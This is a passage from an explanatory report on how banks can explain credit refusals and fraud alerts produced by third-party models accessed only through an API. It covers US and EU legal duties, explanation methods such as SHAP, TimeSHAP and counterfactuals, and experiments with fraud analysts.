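Both versions of the notice would be lawful. With three factors, they would list the same reasons in a different order, but with thirty, the choice of comparison group could determine which four appear. The applicant cannot tell which group the lender used. The sample letter for scored applications in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives the reasons she did not score well "compared with other applicants", without specifying which applicants. If she plans to reapply, she would probably learn more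 from a comparison with applicants who narrowly passed, because it shows where she falls short of people who got credit. But the average for that group is based on fewer people and changes whenever the bank moves its pass mark.

Boosted trees assign no points to individual factors, so a lender can't apply either method literally. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. The natural extension is to compute Shapley values by comparing the refused applicant with those who narrowly passed or with all applicants. But the original methods produce no results for boosted trees, so nobody can check whether the Shapley results are similar. A bank can still run its explanation software on an old scorecard, where both methods work, and see whether it selects the same reasons.

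The provider may also have compared the applicant with a different group from the one the bank has in mind. The commentary allows lenders to use averages calculated during the system's development, so a provider might base its reason codes on comparing a farmer in Iowa with applicants to lenders all over the country. The bank would have to ask the provider which group it used.

### The credit score needs its own explanation

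The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty when a lender has used a credit score and bases a refusal at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must then disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the statute requires these factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score. An unstable ranking is therefore a problem even if the same four factors always appear.

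Disclosing the key factors in an applicant's credit score does not satisfy ECOA. Suppose a credit bureau gives an applicant a score of 640, mainly because her credit history is short. The bank's bought-in model combines that score with her income and the loan amount, and the bank refuses her mainly because the loan is too large for her income. The letter should list her short history as a key factor in the bureau's score and the loan's size relative to her income as a reason for the refusal. If it listed only her short history, she might spend two years building up a credit history, apply for the same amount and be refused again.

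What the applicant must be told also depends on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses the example of rental history. If the history came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender has to name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. If it came from another outside source, she has 60 days to ask in writing about the nature of the information. A bank whose provider adds data behind the API therefore has to know the source to send the right notice. The provider may itself be a consumer reporting agency, because the FCRA covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to sell reports to others.

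### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. One of them, circular 2022-03 of May 2022, affirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is the most direct warning US officials have given about using post-hoc explanations for refusal letters.

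In Circular 2023-03 (September 2023), the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate or too vague. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

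The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit, has published advice for consumers' lawyers on how to keep using them in court (NCLC (2025)).

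The lender's duties are almost unchanged, because the circulars were policy statements that created no requirements. ECOA still requires the lender to give specific reasons. Regulation B and its commentary still require it to name the factors it actually scored, with no exception for complex or third-party models. The appendix with the sample forms still warns that ticking the closest listed reason is not enough if the lender did not use that factor.

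Lenders have mostly lost detail, such as the examples about professions and shopping. The regulation also has no equivalent to the warning about post-hoc explanations. A lender could now argue that it was reasonable to rely on SHAP without checking its accuracy, but that would not correct any wrong reason it gave an applicant.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but left the section on refusal notices alone. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective 90 days later, the agency took the position that ECOA does not forbid neutral lending rules merely because they affect some groups worse than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two organisations sued over these changes on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair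 Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit does not concern refusal notices, so the duty to give reasons should remain whoever wins.

Accurate notices may now matter more to applicants who suspect discrimination. Under the new rule, an applicant must show that the lender treated her differently or deliberately used a stand-in for a trait such as race, and the reasons stated in the notice may be her first evidence.

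### Enforcement, and a new law in Colorado

State officials can also enforce these duties. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case with Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The case covered several alleged violations, including discrimination, so the amount is a poor guide to the penalty for inaccurate notices alone. Earnest denied the allegations.

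The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the notices allegedly went wrong. Employees who refused applicants by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some of the educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee who could not see why the scoring model had refused the applicant then had to infer the reason.

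Earnest used its own models, but a bank with API-only access could easily end up in the same position, because the provider's list of reason codes works like the drop-down menu. If the model uses 80 features and the provider has 40 codes, some codes must cover several features or some features must have none. Before using the model, a bank can ask for a table of the code assigned to each feature.

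The settlement also requires Earnest to keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how Earnest used that prediction. It must also keep an inventory of the parameters of every underwriting model in use. A bank that queries a model through an API could store the data it sends and the scores it receives, but it would need the provider's cooperation to record the model's parameters or any data the provider adds.

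Lenders can also give false reasons that don't come from a model. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) reports a CFPB consent order of 8 November 2023 over inadequate and inaccurate reasons at a major bank. The CFPB alleged that staff at the bank, Citibank, had refused credit card applicants because their surnames looked Armenian and then given other reasons. An accurate explanation of a model would not expose this, because the false reason comes from the staff.

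Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require more than federal law does. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes. A bank can't show her data that a provider looked up and never passed on, so it may have to renegotiate its contract with the provider. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, where a lender may use AI long after approving the loan.

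### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may make a decision solely by automated means that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank and the company that provides its scores could each try to avoid giving this information. The provider could argue that it only calculates a score and the bank decides, while the bank could argue that it doesn't know how the provider calculated it.

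The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question on 7 December 2023 in SCHUFA Holding, case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but refused to disclose what information it had used or how it had weighted each item, because it regarded these as trade secrets.

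The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the lender generally doesn't have the explanation and so couldn't give it to the applicant. A bank with API-only access to a model is in this position.

The court set no numerical test for when a bank "draws strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 600 almost certainly does, but if its underwriters approved 40 of those 100 based on other evidence, it would have a much better argument that people make the decision.

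SCHUFA kept its own records on consumers and decided how to score them. A provider that only runs a calculation on a bank's data, following the bank's instructions, may have a different role under the GDPR. The bank would then probably have to give the explanation, even though only the provider knows how the model works.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The CJEU explained what counts as meaningful information in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce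 that ruling, but it declined, and the court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

The CJEU decided that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's personal data to reach the result. She must be able to check whether the data are correct and whether they fit the result, which they did not seem to do in her case. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

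According to datenrecht.ch's summary of the CJEU judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. So a provider that handed over every tree in a boosted-tree model, which may have several hundred, could still fall short of this requirement. But the court suggested that it might be enough to tell an applicant to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The applicant in the invented model could be told that with low utilisation, her estimated probability of default would have been 18% instead of 40%, and the bank would have approved her.

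Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the applicant's interest against the company's and decides how much the applicant may see. Section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU found that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, a ruling discussed in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

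This compromise suits the provider because the applicant gets an explanation but usually not the model. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on cdbf.ch, describes this result in its title. The compromise also gives the applicant a protection that US notices lack, because a judge or regulator can check the explanation against the provider's actual calculation. Neither she nor a bank with API-only access can do that.

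### Two newer EU rights

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers more direct rights against the lender. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" loans, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. She can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and request a review. The lender must tell her about these rights.

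These rights apply if the assessment involves automated processing, whereas the GDPR restricts only decisions made solely by automated means. A bank whose underwriters approve 40 of 100 low-scoring applicants might therefore fall outside the GDPR restriction but would still have to explain the decision under the directive. The bank would need to get the model's logic from its provider, and the reviewer would need to understand it well enough to depart from the score.

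Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation from an organisation that makes a decision affecting them based on a high-risk system, such as one for consumer credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so in consumer lending it will mostly matter for loans those laws don't cover, perhaps mortgages.

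It is not entirely clear when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed to December 2027, so it may formally have applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But it relies on the postponed rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until they apply.

### Which explanations satisfy these duties?

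Feature attributions fit US law best, while the CJEU's judgment is more favourable to counterfactuals:

| Explanation | Regulation B: principal reasons | FCRA: key factors in a credit score | EU: meaningful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values against a group of applicants | Suitable if accurate and if they cover every feature that counted | Suitable, but the bureau usually has to calculate them | Useful once put into plain words |
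| Counterfactual | Not enough alone, because it can omit a principal reason | Not enough, because it does not rank the factors | May be enough to explain the logic |
| Provider's reason codes | Enough if each code names a factor the model scored | The usual form | Probably too brief alone |

A counterfactual that lists only what an applicant can change can fail to meet US requirements. For the applicant in the invented model, a good search would suggest lower utilisation and leave out the missed payments, which she can't undo. But missed payments were a principal reason for the refusal, so Regulation B requires the bank to name them. The bank could give the required reasons and add the suggestion about utilisation separately.

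Some kinds of Shapley value are also risky for notices. The commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors actually scored, but conditional values and Rule of Thumb can both give weight to a feature that the model never uses. Interventional values are therefore safer.

If a bank calculates one value for credit limit, balance and utilisation together, it won't know which of them to name as a reason for the refusal. A letter that cites "your use of credit cards" may be too vague. According to the appendix with the sample forms, lenders should disclose bank references and other credit references separately if they treat them as distinct factors, and the same logic would apply to balance and utilisation. To find out which to name, the bank could query the model again, changing one of the three features at a time and leaving out combinations that could not occur.

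Data that the provider adds are a bigger problem. If the provider looks up an applicant's missed payments and they are a principal reason for the refusal, a letter based on the bank's own Shapley values would omit them, however many queries the bank had made. A reason code from the provider is then better evidence than the Shapley values.

SHAP's top reason can change from run to run, so a bank should test each reason by querying the model before giving it to the applicant. To do this, the bank replaces the applicant's value for the feature with that of a typical approved applicant. If the score barely improves, the bank should find out why.

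### Who is liable when the provider's reason is wrong?

In the US, the lender must give the notice, so it is normally liable to the applicant. Under ECOA, an applicant can claim actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, with separate limits for class actions. A contract may require the model provider to compensate the lender for a wrong reason code, but the lender still has its duty to the applicant.

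The commentary protects a lender from a third party's mistakes in notices that the third party sends to the applicant, for example when a broker has submitted her application to several lenders. To qualify, the lender must have given the third party accurate information in time and must have reasonable procedures to prevent violations. The protection doesn't cover a bank that receives a wrong reason from its provider and prints it in its own letter.

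Regulation B also excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable procedures to avoid them. If a software fault swaps two codes in one batch of letters, a bank that checks its letters and quickly corrects the mistake might qualify. A method that regularly picks the wrong reason would hardly count as a clerical mistake, and a bank that never tested the provider's codes would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

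In the EU, a refused applicant may be able to ask both the bank and the company that scored her for an explanation. After the SCHUFA judgment, the scoring company can owe her one under the GDPR if the bank draws strongly on its score. The bank owes her one under the Consumer Credit Directive, and Article 86 of the AI Act also places its duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. If the two explanations conflict, she has good grounds to ask a regulator to examine the calculation.

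### Do applicants understand the explanations?

Few experiments have tested this on credit decisions, and their results are not encouraging. In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported an online experiment in which people judged algorithm-assisted credit decisions, some of which contained errors. The type of explanation affected how well people spotted errors, but the effect depended on the kind of error, and extra information about how the algorithm worked could make them worse at spotting errors. This supports the CJEU's view that a description of every step would not help an applicant challenge a decision.

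An earlier study, *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), measured whether people thought decisions were fair, using scenarios that included a loan application. The explanations described how much each input had counted, what change would have altered the result, or a similar past case. The style of explanation affected people's judgments mainly when they could compare several styles. A real applicant receives only one letter, so her opinion of the decision's fairness may depend more on the refusal itself than on the style of explanation. Fairness ratings also don't show whether she has understood the letter, since people can find a wrong explanation fair.

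Both experiments used imaginary decisions, and neither shows what refused borrowers do next. A bank could find out more by giving its letters to a few hundred people and asking what they would change before applying again. It could then submit the changed applications through the API and count how many would be approved. If most people whose letter cited "length of residence" concluded that they should move house, the letter would do them more harm than good, even though it would be lawful in the United States.

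## Do fraud models need different explanations?

The explanation methods described so far also work on fraud models, but fraud detection changes what a useful explanation contains, who should see it and whether a bank can compute it through an API.

### How fraud scoring differs

Fraud models return results within milliseconds, and firms often retrain them daily or weekly, according to *Opening the black box*, an article from the trade body The Payments Association. Banks cannot run KernelSHAP in that time, but they can run it afterwards on the few payments that analysts review. They have to do so quickly, because the provider may have replaced the model by the following week.

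The outcomes are also less certain than in lending. A lender eventually learns whether an approved borrower repaid. A bank learns of a fraud mostly when a customer notices and reports it, so it records some frauds as honest payments. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fraud detection system from Royal Bank of Canada, lists late discovery and reliance on manual reports among the reasons banks label only some frauds. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest.

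Fraudsters also adapt. A borrower who learns that high utilisation counts against her may pay down her debt, which probably makes her a better risk, but a thief who learns that large payments attract attention keeps stealing in smaller amounts.

Finally, evidence of fraud often lies outside the payment, so a list of the payment's own features would omit it. A £480 payment is unremarkable on its own, but it is more suspicious if someone changed the account's password an hour earlier, or if the receiving account has taken transfers from ten fraud victims.

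### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 84% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reported almost exactly these rates for a real model that detects account takeovers, where a criminal gains control of someone's bank account. The model would catch 84 frauds and flag 999 honest payments, so about 12 of every 13 alerts would be false. At a minute each, the 1,083 alerts would take 18 hours to review. An explanation that added ten seconds to each review would add three hours.

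The share of fraud alerts that are false depends as much on how rare fraud is as on how good the model is. In the main test by Xu and colleagues, 88 of 3,418 business clients were fraudulent. Their system flagged 103 clients, of whom 83 were fraudulent. If only one client in a thousand were fraudulent and the error rates stayed the same, about six of every seven alerts would be false.

A bank can shorten the queue by reviewing only the highest scores. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can review about 100. Over four weeks, analysts confirmed 89% of the cases they reviewed, but they did not examine mules with lower scores. In a separate test, 82% of known mules scored above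 the threshold, but that test used only cases that analysts had reviewed, so the model may miss more than 18% of all mules.

When 12 of every 13 alerts are false alarms, an analyst mainly needs help dismissing legitimate payments quickly. At OCBC, where nine in ten alerts are correct, the harder task is noticing the occasional honest customer.

### What analysts, validators and customers need

An analyst who has to clear or block the £480 payment needs facts she can check, such as a new device or a delivery address the customer has never used. A chart that gives "device age" 0.21 points is less helpful. OCBC's analysts first received SHAP charts, which they found slow to interpret if they didn't know how the bank defined each feature. The bank then had a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into short text.

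The analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the texts made it easier to judge alerts, but nobody measured whether the texts made them faster or more accurate. The share of confirmed alerts rose from 61% to 89% when the new system replaced the bank's old rules, but the bank also changed the detection method, so the rise is weak evidence that the texts helped. In a trial on 20 alerts, the best of three language models averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The three models' errors included overstating SHAP values tenfold. Evidence of how such texts affect analysts' work is scarce elsewhere too. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. Three had evidence from users, and none gave a clean figure for the time per decision.

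A validator wants to know whether the model relies on a spurious signal. Suppose the training data contain a "card replaced" field, which staff fill in after confirming a fraud. The field predicts past frauds almost perfectly, but it is empty when a live payment arrives. Attributions across many past cases would reveal the problem, because this field would dominate them.

Other signals, such as the customer's age, are harder to judge. Bento and colleagues found that age contributed strongly to the takeover model's scores, and a later audit showed more false alarms for older customers. Age was also the most important feature at OCBC. It may help predict fraud, since criminals often target older people, but a validator should check whether honest older customers have more payments blocked as a result.

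A customer whose payment is blocked mostly wants it released. Asking her to confirm it in the bank's app will usually help her more than explaining the score. She needs a reason if the bank relies on a wrong fact, such as a fraud marker that belongs to someone else with the same name.

### What a bank may tell a suspect

Counterfactual explanations help borrowers, but in fraud detection they can also show a thief how to get a payment approved. If the bank tells him it would have approved £300, he will try £300. Precise reasons for each refusal would also let him find the model's limits by repeatedly halving the range between approved and refused values, much as a bank can. So a bank has good reason to give its analysts the full explanation and customers a general one, such as "this payment looked unusual".

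Confidentiality law adds a stricter limit once a bank reports a suspicion to the authorities. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and the regulations extend this to information that would reveal the report's existence. The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to disclose such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. EU anti-money-laundering law has a similar ban.

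These rules protect the report and any investigation, but they do not require silence about every declined payment, and payment law often requires banks to tell the customer. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless other law forbids it.

An automated explanation can breach confidentiality by accident. Some of OCBC's features measure a customer's dealings with people named in suspicious transaction reports. An analyst may need that information, but software that copied it into a letter to the customer could reveal that a report exists. A bank that buys its model should therefore ask the provider which reason codes draw on such reports, and keep those codes out of customer letters.

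### Experiments with fraud analysts

Two linked experiments tested whether explanations help fraud analysts, using the same three professional analysts and real purchases from the same online retailer. The purchases had mid-range scores, where the retailer's model was unsure. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared how the analysts did with the purchase data alone, the data with the model's score, or both with an explanation. Each explanation listed six features, chosen by LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. The analysts judged 200 purchases in each condition without explanations and 300 with each explanation method.

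*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting, with 500 purchases per condition. It added two placebos, one with explanations made of randomly chosen features and one with explanations made of irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

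| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
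| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the score made the analysts faster but left their accuracy barely above chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

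The changes in the task probably account for much of the difference. Jesus and colleagues rebalanced the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the actual rate of 15%, which is closer to what the analysts expected from their work. They also let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as in the real job, and counted each escalation as ten minutes. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved.

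The choice of measure also matters. At a 15% fraud rate, someone who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate, more accurate than the analysts were in any condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue. They calculated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, and blocking an honest one costs $80 on average. If all purchases were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

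The study had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first of the explanations, so some of the extra time they took with SHAP may come from unfamiliarity. The result gives good reason to doubt that six feature values help an experienced analyst, but explanations that give her new facts could still help. In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

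Later evidence comes mostly from other fields. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI support produced only small gains, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, mostly when the AI was wrong.

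Security analysts do similar work to fraud analysts, and one result from security is more favourable. *ContextBuddy* (2025) found that a tool that pointed people to the relevant features of network intrusion alerts raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut the time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. But accuracy stayed at 65.4% with a version that gave guidance repeatedly.

A bank that wants to test its own explanations could borrow the design of *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which involved 167 security analysts. One group saw suspicious emails in random order. A second group saw them in the order the AI chose, along with its verdicts and reasons, and a third saw them in the AI's order without the verdicts or reasons. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of the AI's ordering from that of its verdicts and reasons.

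### Explaining a sequence of events

Some fraud models take an account's history as input, in the form of a sequence of logins, payments and settings changes. Ordinary KernelSHAP varies only the latest event, so it attributes none of the model's score to earlier events. TimeSHAP (Bento et al.) extends KernelSHAP to the whole sequence and needs only an API that accepts sequences.

The method arranges the history as a grid, with a column for each event and a row for each feature. It measures an event's contribution by replacing its column with average values, and a feature's contribution by replacing its row across all events. It then estimates Shapley values from the model's scores for these altered histories, as KernelSHAP does.

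The median history had about 139 events, far too many to compute exact values. TimeSHAP therefore groups the oldest events into one block, choosing the cutoff so that together they contribute almost nothing. This reduced the median to 14 items, which have 16,384 combinations. At the invented price of one cent a call, exact values for one such alert would cost about $164. For longer histories, TimeSHAP still has to sample, and its values varied a good deal across ten repeated runs, even with the older events grouped.

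In one alert, an account with 286 events received a score of 0.84, of which the payment being scored contributed only 0.001. A change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the payment just before the current one contributed 0.24. A settings change followed by a login and then a payment is a familiar pattern in stolen accounts. An analyst who saw this explanation would know to call the customer on a number the bank held before the change.

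Across all the alerts, earlier events accounted for 59% of the score on average and the latest event for 41%. If the provider stores the history and the bank sends only the current payment, the bank cannot vary those earlier events, and repeated queries are unreliable for the same reason. The bank then needs the provider either to run TimeSHAP or to accept complete test histories.

### Explaining a network of accounts

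Other models score a customer partly by the accounts she deals with. One way to explain such a score is to remove a counterparty from the network and score the customer again:

$$\Delta P(u\to v)=P(v\text{ is fraudulent}\mid N)-P(v\text{ is fraudulent}\mid N\setminus\{u\})$$

Here v is the customer, N is the set of accounts she deals with, and u is the account removed. If her score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without account X, then X contributes 0.60 to her score.

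Removing one account at a time can miss the combined effect of a group. Suppose a customer deals with two accounts in the same fraud ring, X and Y. Her score is 0.90 with both, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. Removing only X or only Y lowers the score by just 0.02, so neither seems to matter. Shapley values would attribute 0.35 of the score to each account. A bank should therefore also try removing connected accounts together.

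Even a large drop in the score shows only what moved it. A customer who paid a known fraudster may be an accomplice or a victim, and the analyst has to find out which.

There is little evidence on network explanations. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a review, found that few studies had tried to explain the neural networks used on network data. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) compares explanations with laundering patterns that the researchers planted in the data. This is a sound test of accuracy, but the results for each pattern come from five transactions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated explanations that traced a path through the network higher than lists of features. Ratings are weak evidence, though, because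 the retailer's analysts grew more confident without making better decisions.

### ChequeMark: a combined system

ChequeMark scores businesses that deposit cheques after hours. The bank makes the money available the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear, so a fraudster can withdraw the money before the cheque bounces. Reviewing one alert by hand can take 20 minutes.

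The system adds up three weighted scores. Boosted trees detect known kinds of fraud. An isolation forest, which needs no fraud labels, measures how few random splits of the data it takes to separate a client from the rest. A graph neural network analyzes the client's links to other accounts. The service scores a batch of clients in two to three seconds and computes explanations afterwards, so they don't delay the decision to hold a deposit.

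Four components produce the explanations, and they differ in what they need from the model:

| Component | What it needs | With API-only access |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, for the boosted trees and isolation forest | The structure of the trees | Fails; KernelSHAP can replace it at a higher cost in queries |
| Gradients, which measure how strongly each counterparty influences the score | The neural network's internal values | Fails |
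| Removal of a counterparty | A new score for an edited network | Works only if the provider accepts edited networks |
| Summary by a language model | The results of the other three | Works, but can be no better than those results |

The provider could run all four and return the results. It would also help if the API returned the three scores separately. The bank cannot tell from the total alone whether a client resembles past fraudsters, behaves oddly or deals with suspicious accounts, and each calls for a different investigation.

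It is also unclear whether the extra models are worth the trouble of explaining. In the main test, the combined system and the boosted trees alone both caught 83 of 88 frauds. In a second test with more new accounts, the combined system caught 80 frauds and the trees caught 79. The data were synthetic, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped fraud officers.

### When suspected fraud leads to a refusal of credit

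A lender usually checks a loan application for fraud as well as for credit risk. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 640, above the cut-off of 600, but the lender refuses her on suspicion of fraud because five other applications that week came from the same device.

In the United States this is still a refusal of credit, and Regulation B has no general exception for suspected fraud, so the lender must give her the usual notice. (Declining a card payment at the till generally doesn't count as adverse action.) "Suspected fraud" is probably too vague a reason, since it is the lender's conclusion and not the facts behind it.

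An accurate reason, such as a shared device, might help a fraud ring avoid detection next time. Lenders must still give reasons when a suspicious activity report is involved, because the secrecy rule covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but generally not the underlying facts. A lender can often name the kind of information that counted against the applicant without describing the test or mentioning a report. If even that would reveal a report, the lender needs legal advice before sending the letter.

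The EU's AI Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk class, but the GDPR still applies to automated refusals. The GDPR lets national law restrict people's right to information where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime. A lender that relies on this restriction should be able to show why disclosing a particular detail would help criminals.

A bank that buys its fraud and credit checks from one provider should insist on a separate score for each, with separate reason codes. If the provider returns only a combined score, the bank may be unable to tell which rules apply to a refusal.

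The bank should also hesitate to refuse credit on a fraud score alone. If 50 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent and the model has the error rates used earlier, it will flag 42 fraudsters and about 100 honest people. Asking everyone flagged for another proof of identity would take some of the honest applicants' time, but refusing them automatically would deny them the loan.

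## How does a bank decide whether the evidence is enough?

Supervisors and lawmakers set no pass mark for explanations, so a bank has to choose its own, preferably before it sees any results. Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard for personal loans with a credit score from an outside provider that uses 30 features. The provider returns a probability of default and four reason codes, and the bank plans to refuse anyone whose probability is 20% or more. The bank has 10,000 past loans, of which 600 ended in default, and the provider can score them using the data as it stood when each borrower applied. The provider also offers a test service where the bank can change all 30 features, including those the provider normally looks up.

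### The validation file

No source sets the sample sizes or pass marks in this table. They are illustrations, as are the results.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical requests | 200 applications, each sent ten times over five days | Same score every time | 188 unchanged |
| Expected direction of effects | 18 features, each changed for 500 applicants | At most 2% of applicants move the wrong way by over half a percentage point | 17 features pass |
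| Overlap of the top four reasons across runs | 100 refused applicants, five runs each | Average overlap of 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Correcting the cited factors | 300 refused applicants | 80% approved | 88% |
| Provider's reason codes against the bank's estimates | The same 100 refused applicants | At least three of four agree for 80 applicants | 74 applicants |
| Results by customer group | 10,000 past loans | In each group, defaults within two standard deviations of the forecast | One group fails |
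| Comparison with a transparent model | The same 10,000 loans | A lead of 0.02 in AUC | 0.03 |

**Repeated requests.** Twelve applications changed score, all on the same night, because the provider had released a small unannounced update. The bank asked for a fixed version and repeated the test, and all 200 applications kept their scores. The bank can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar applications would change score.

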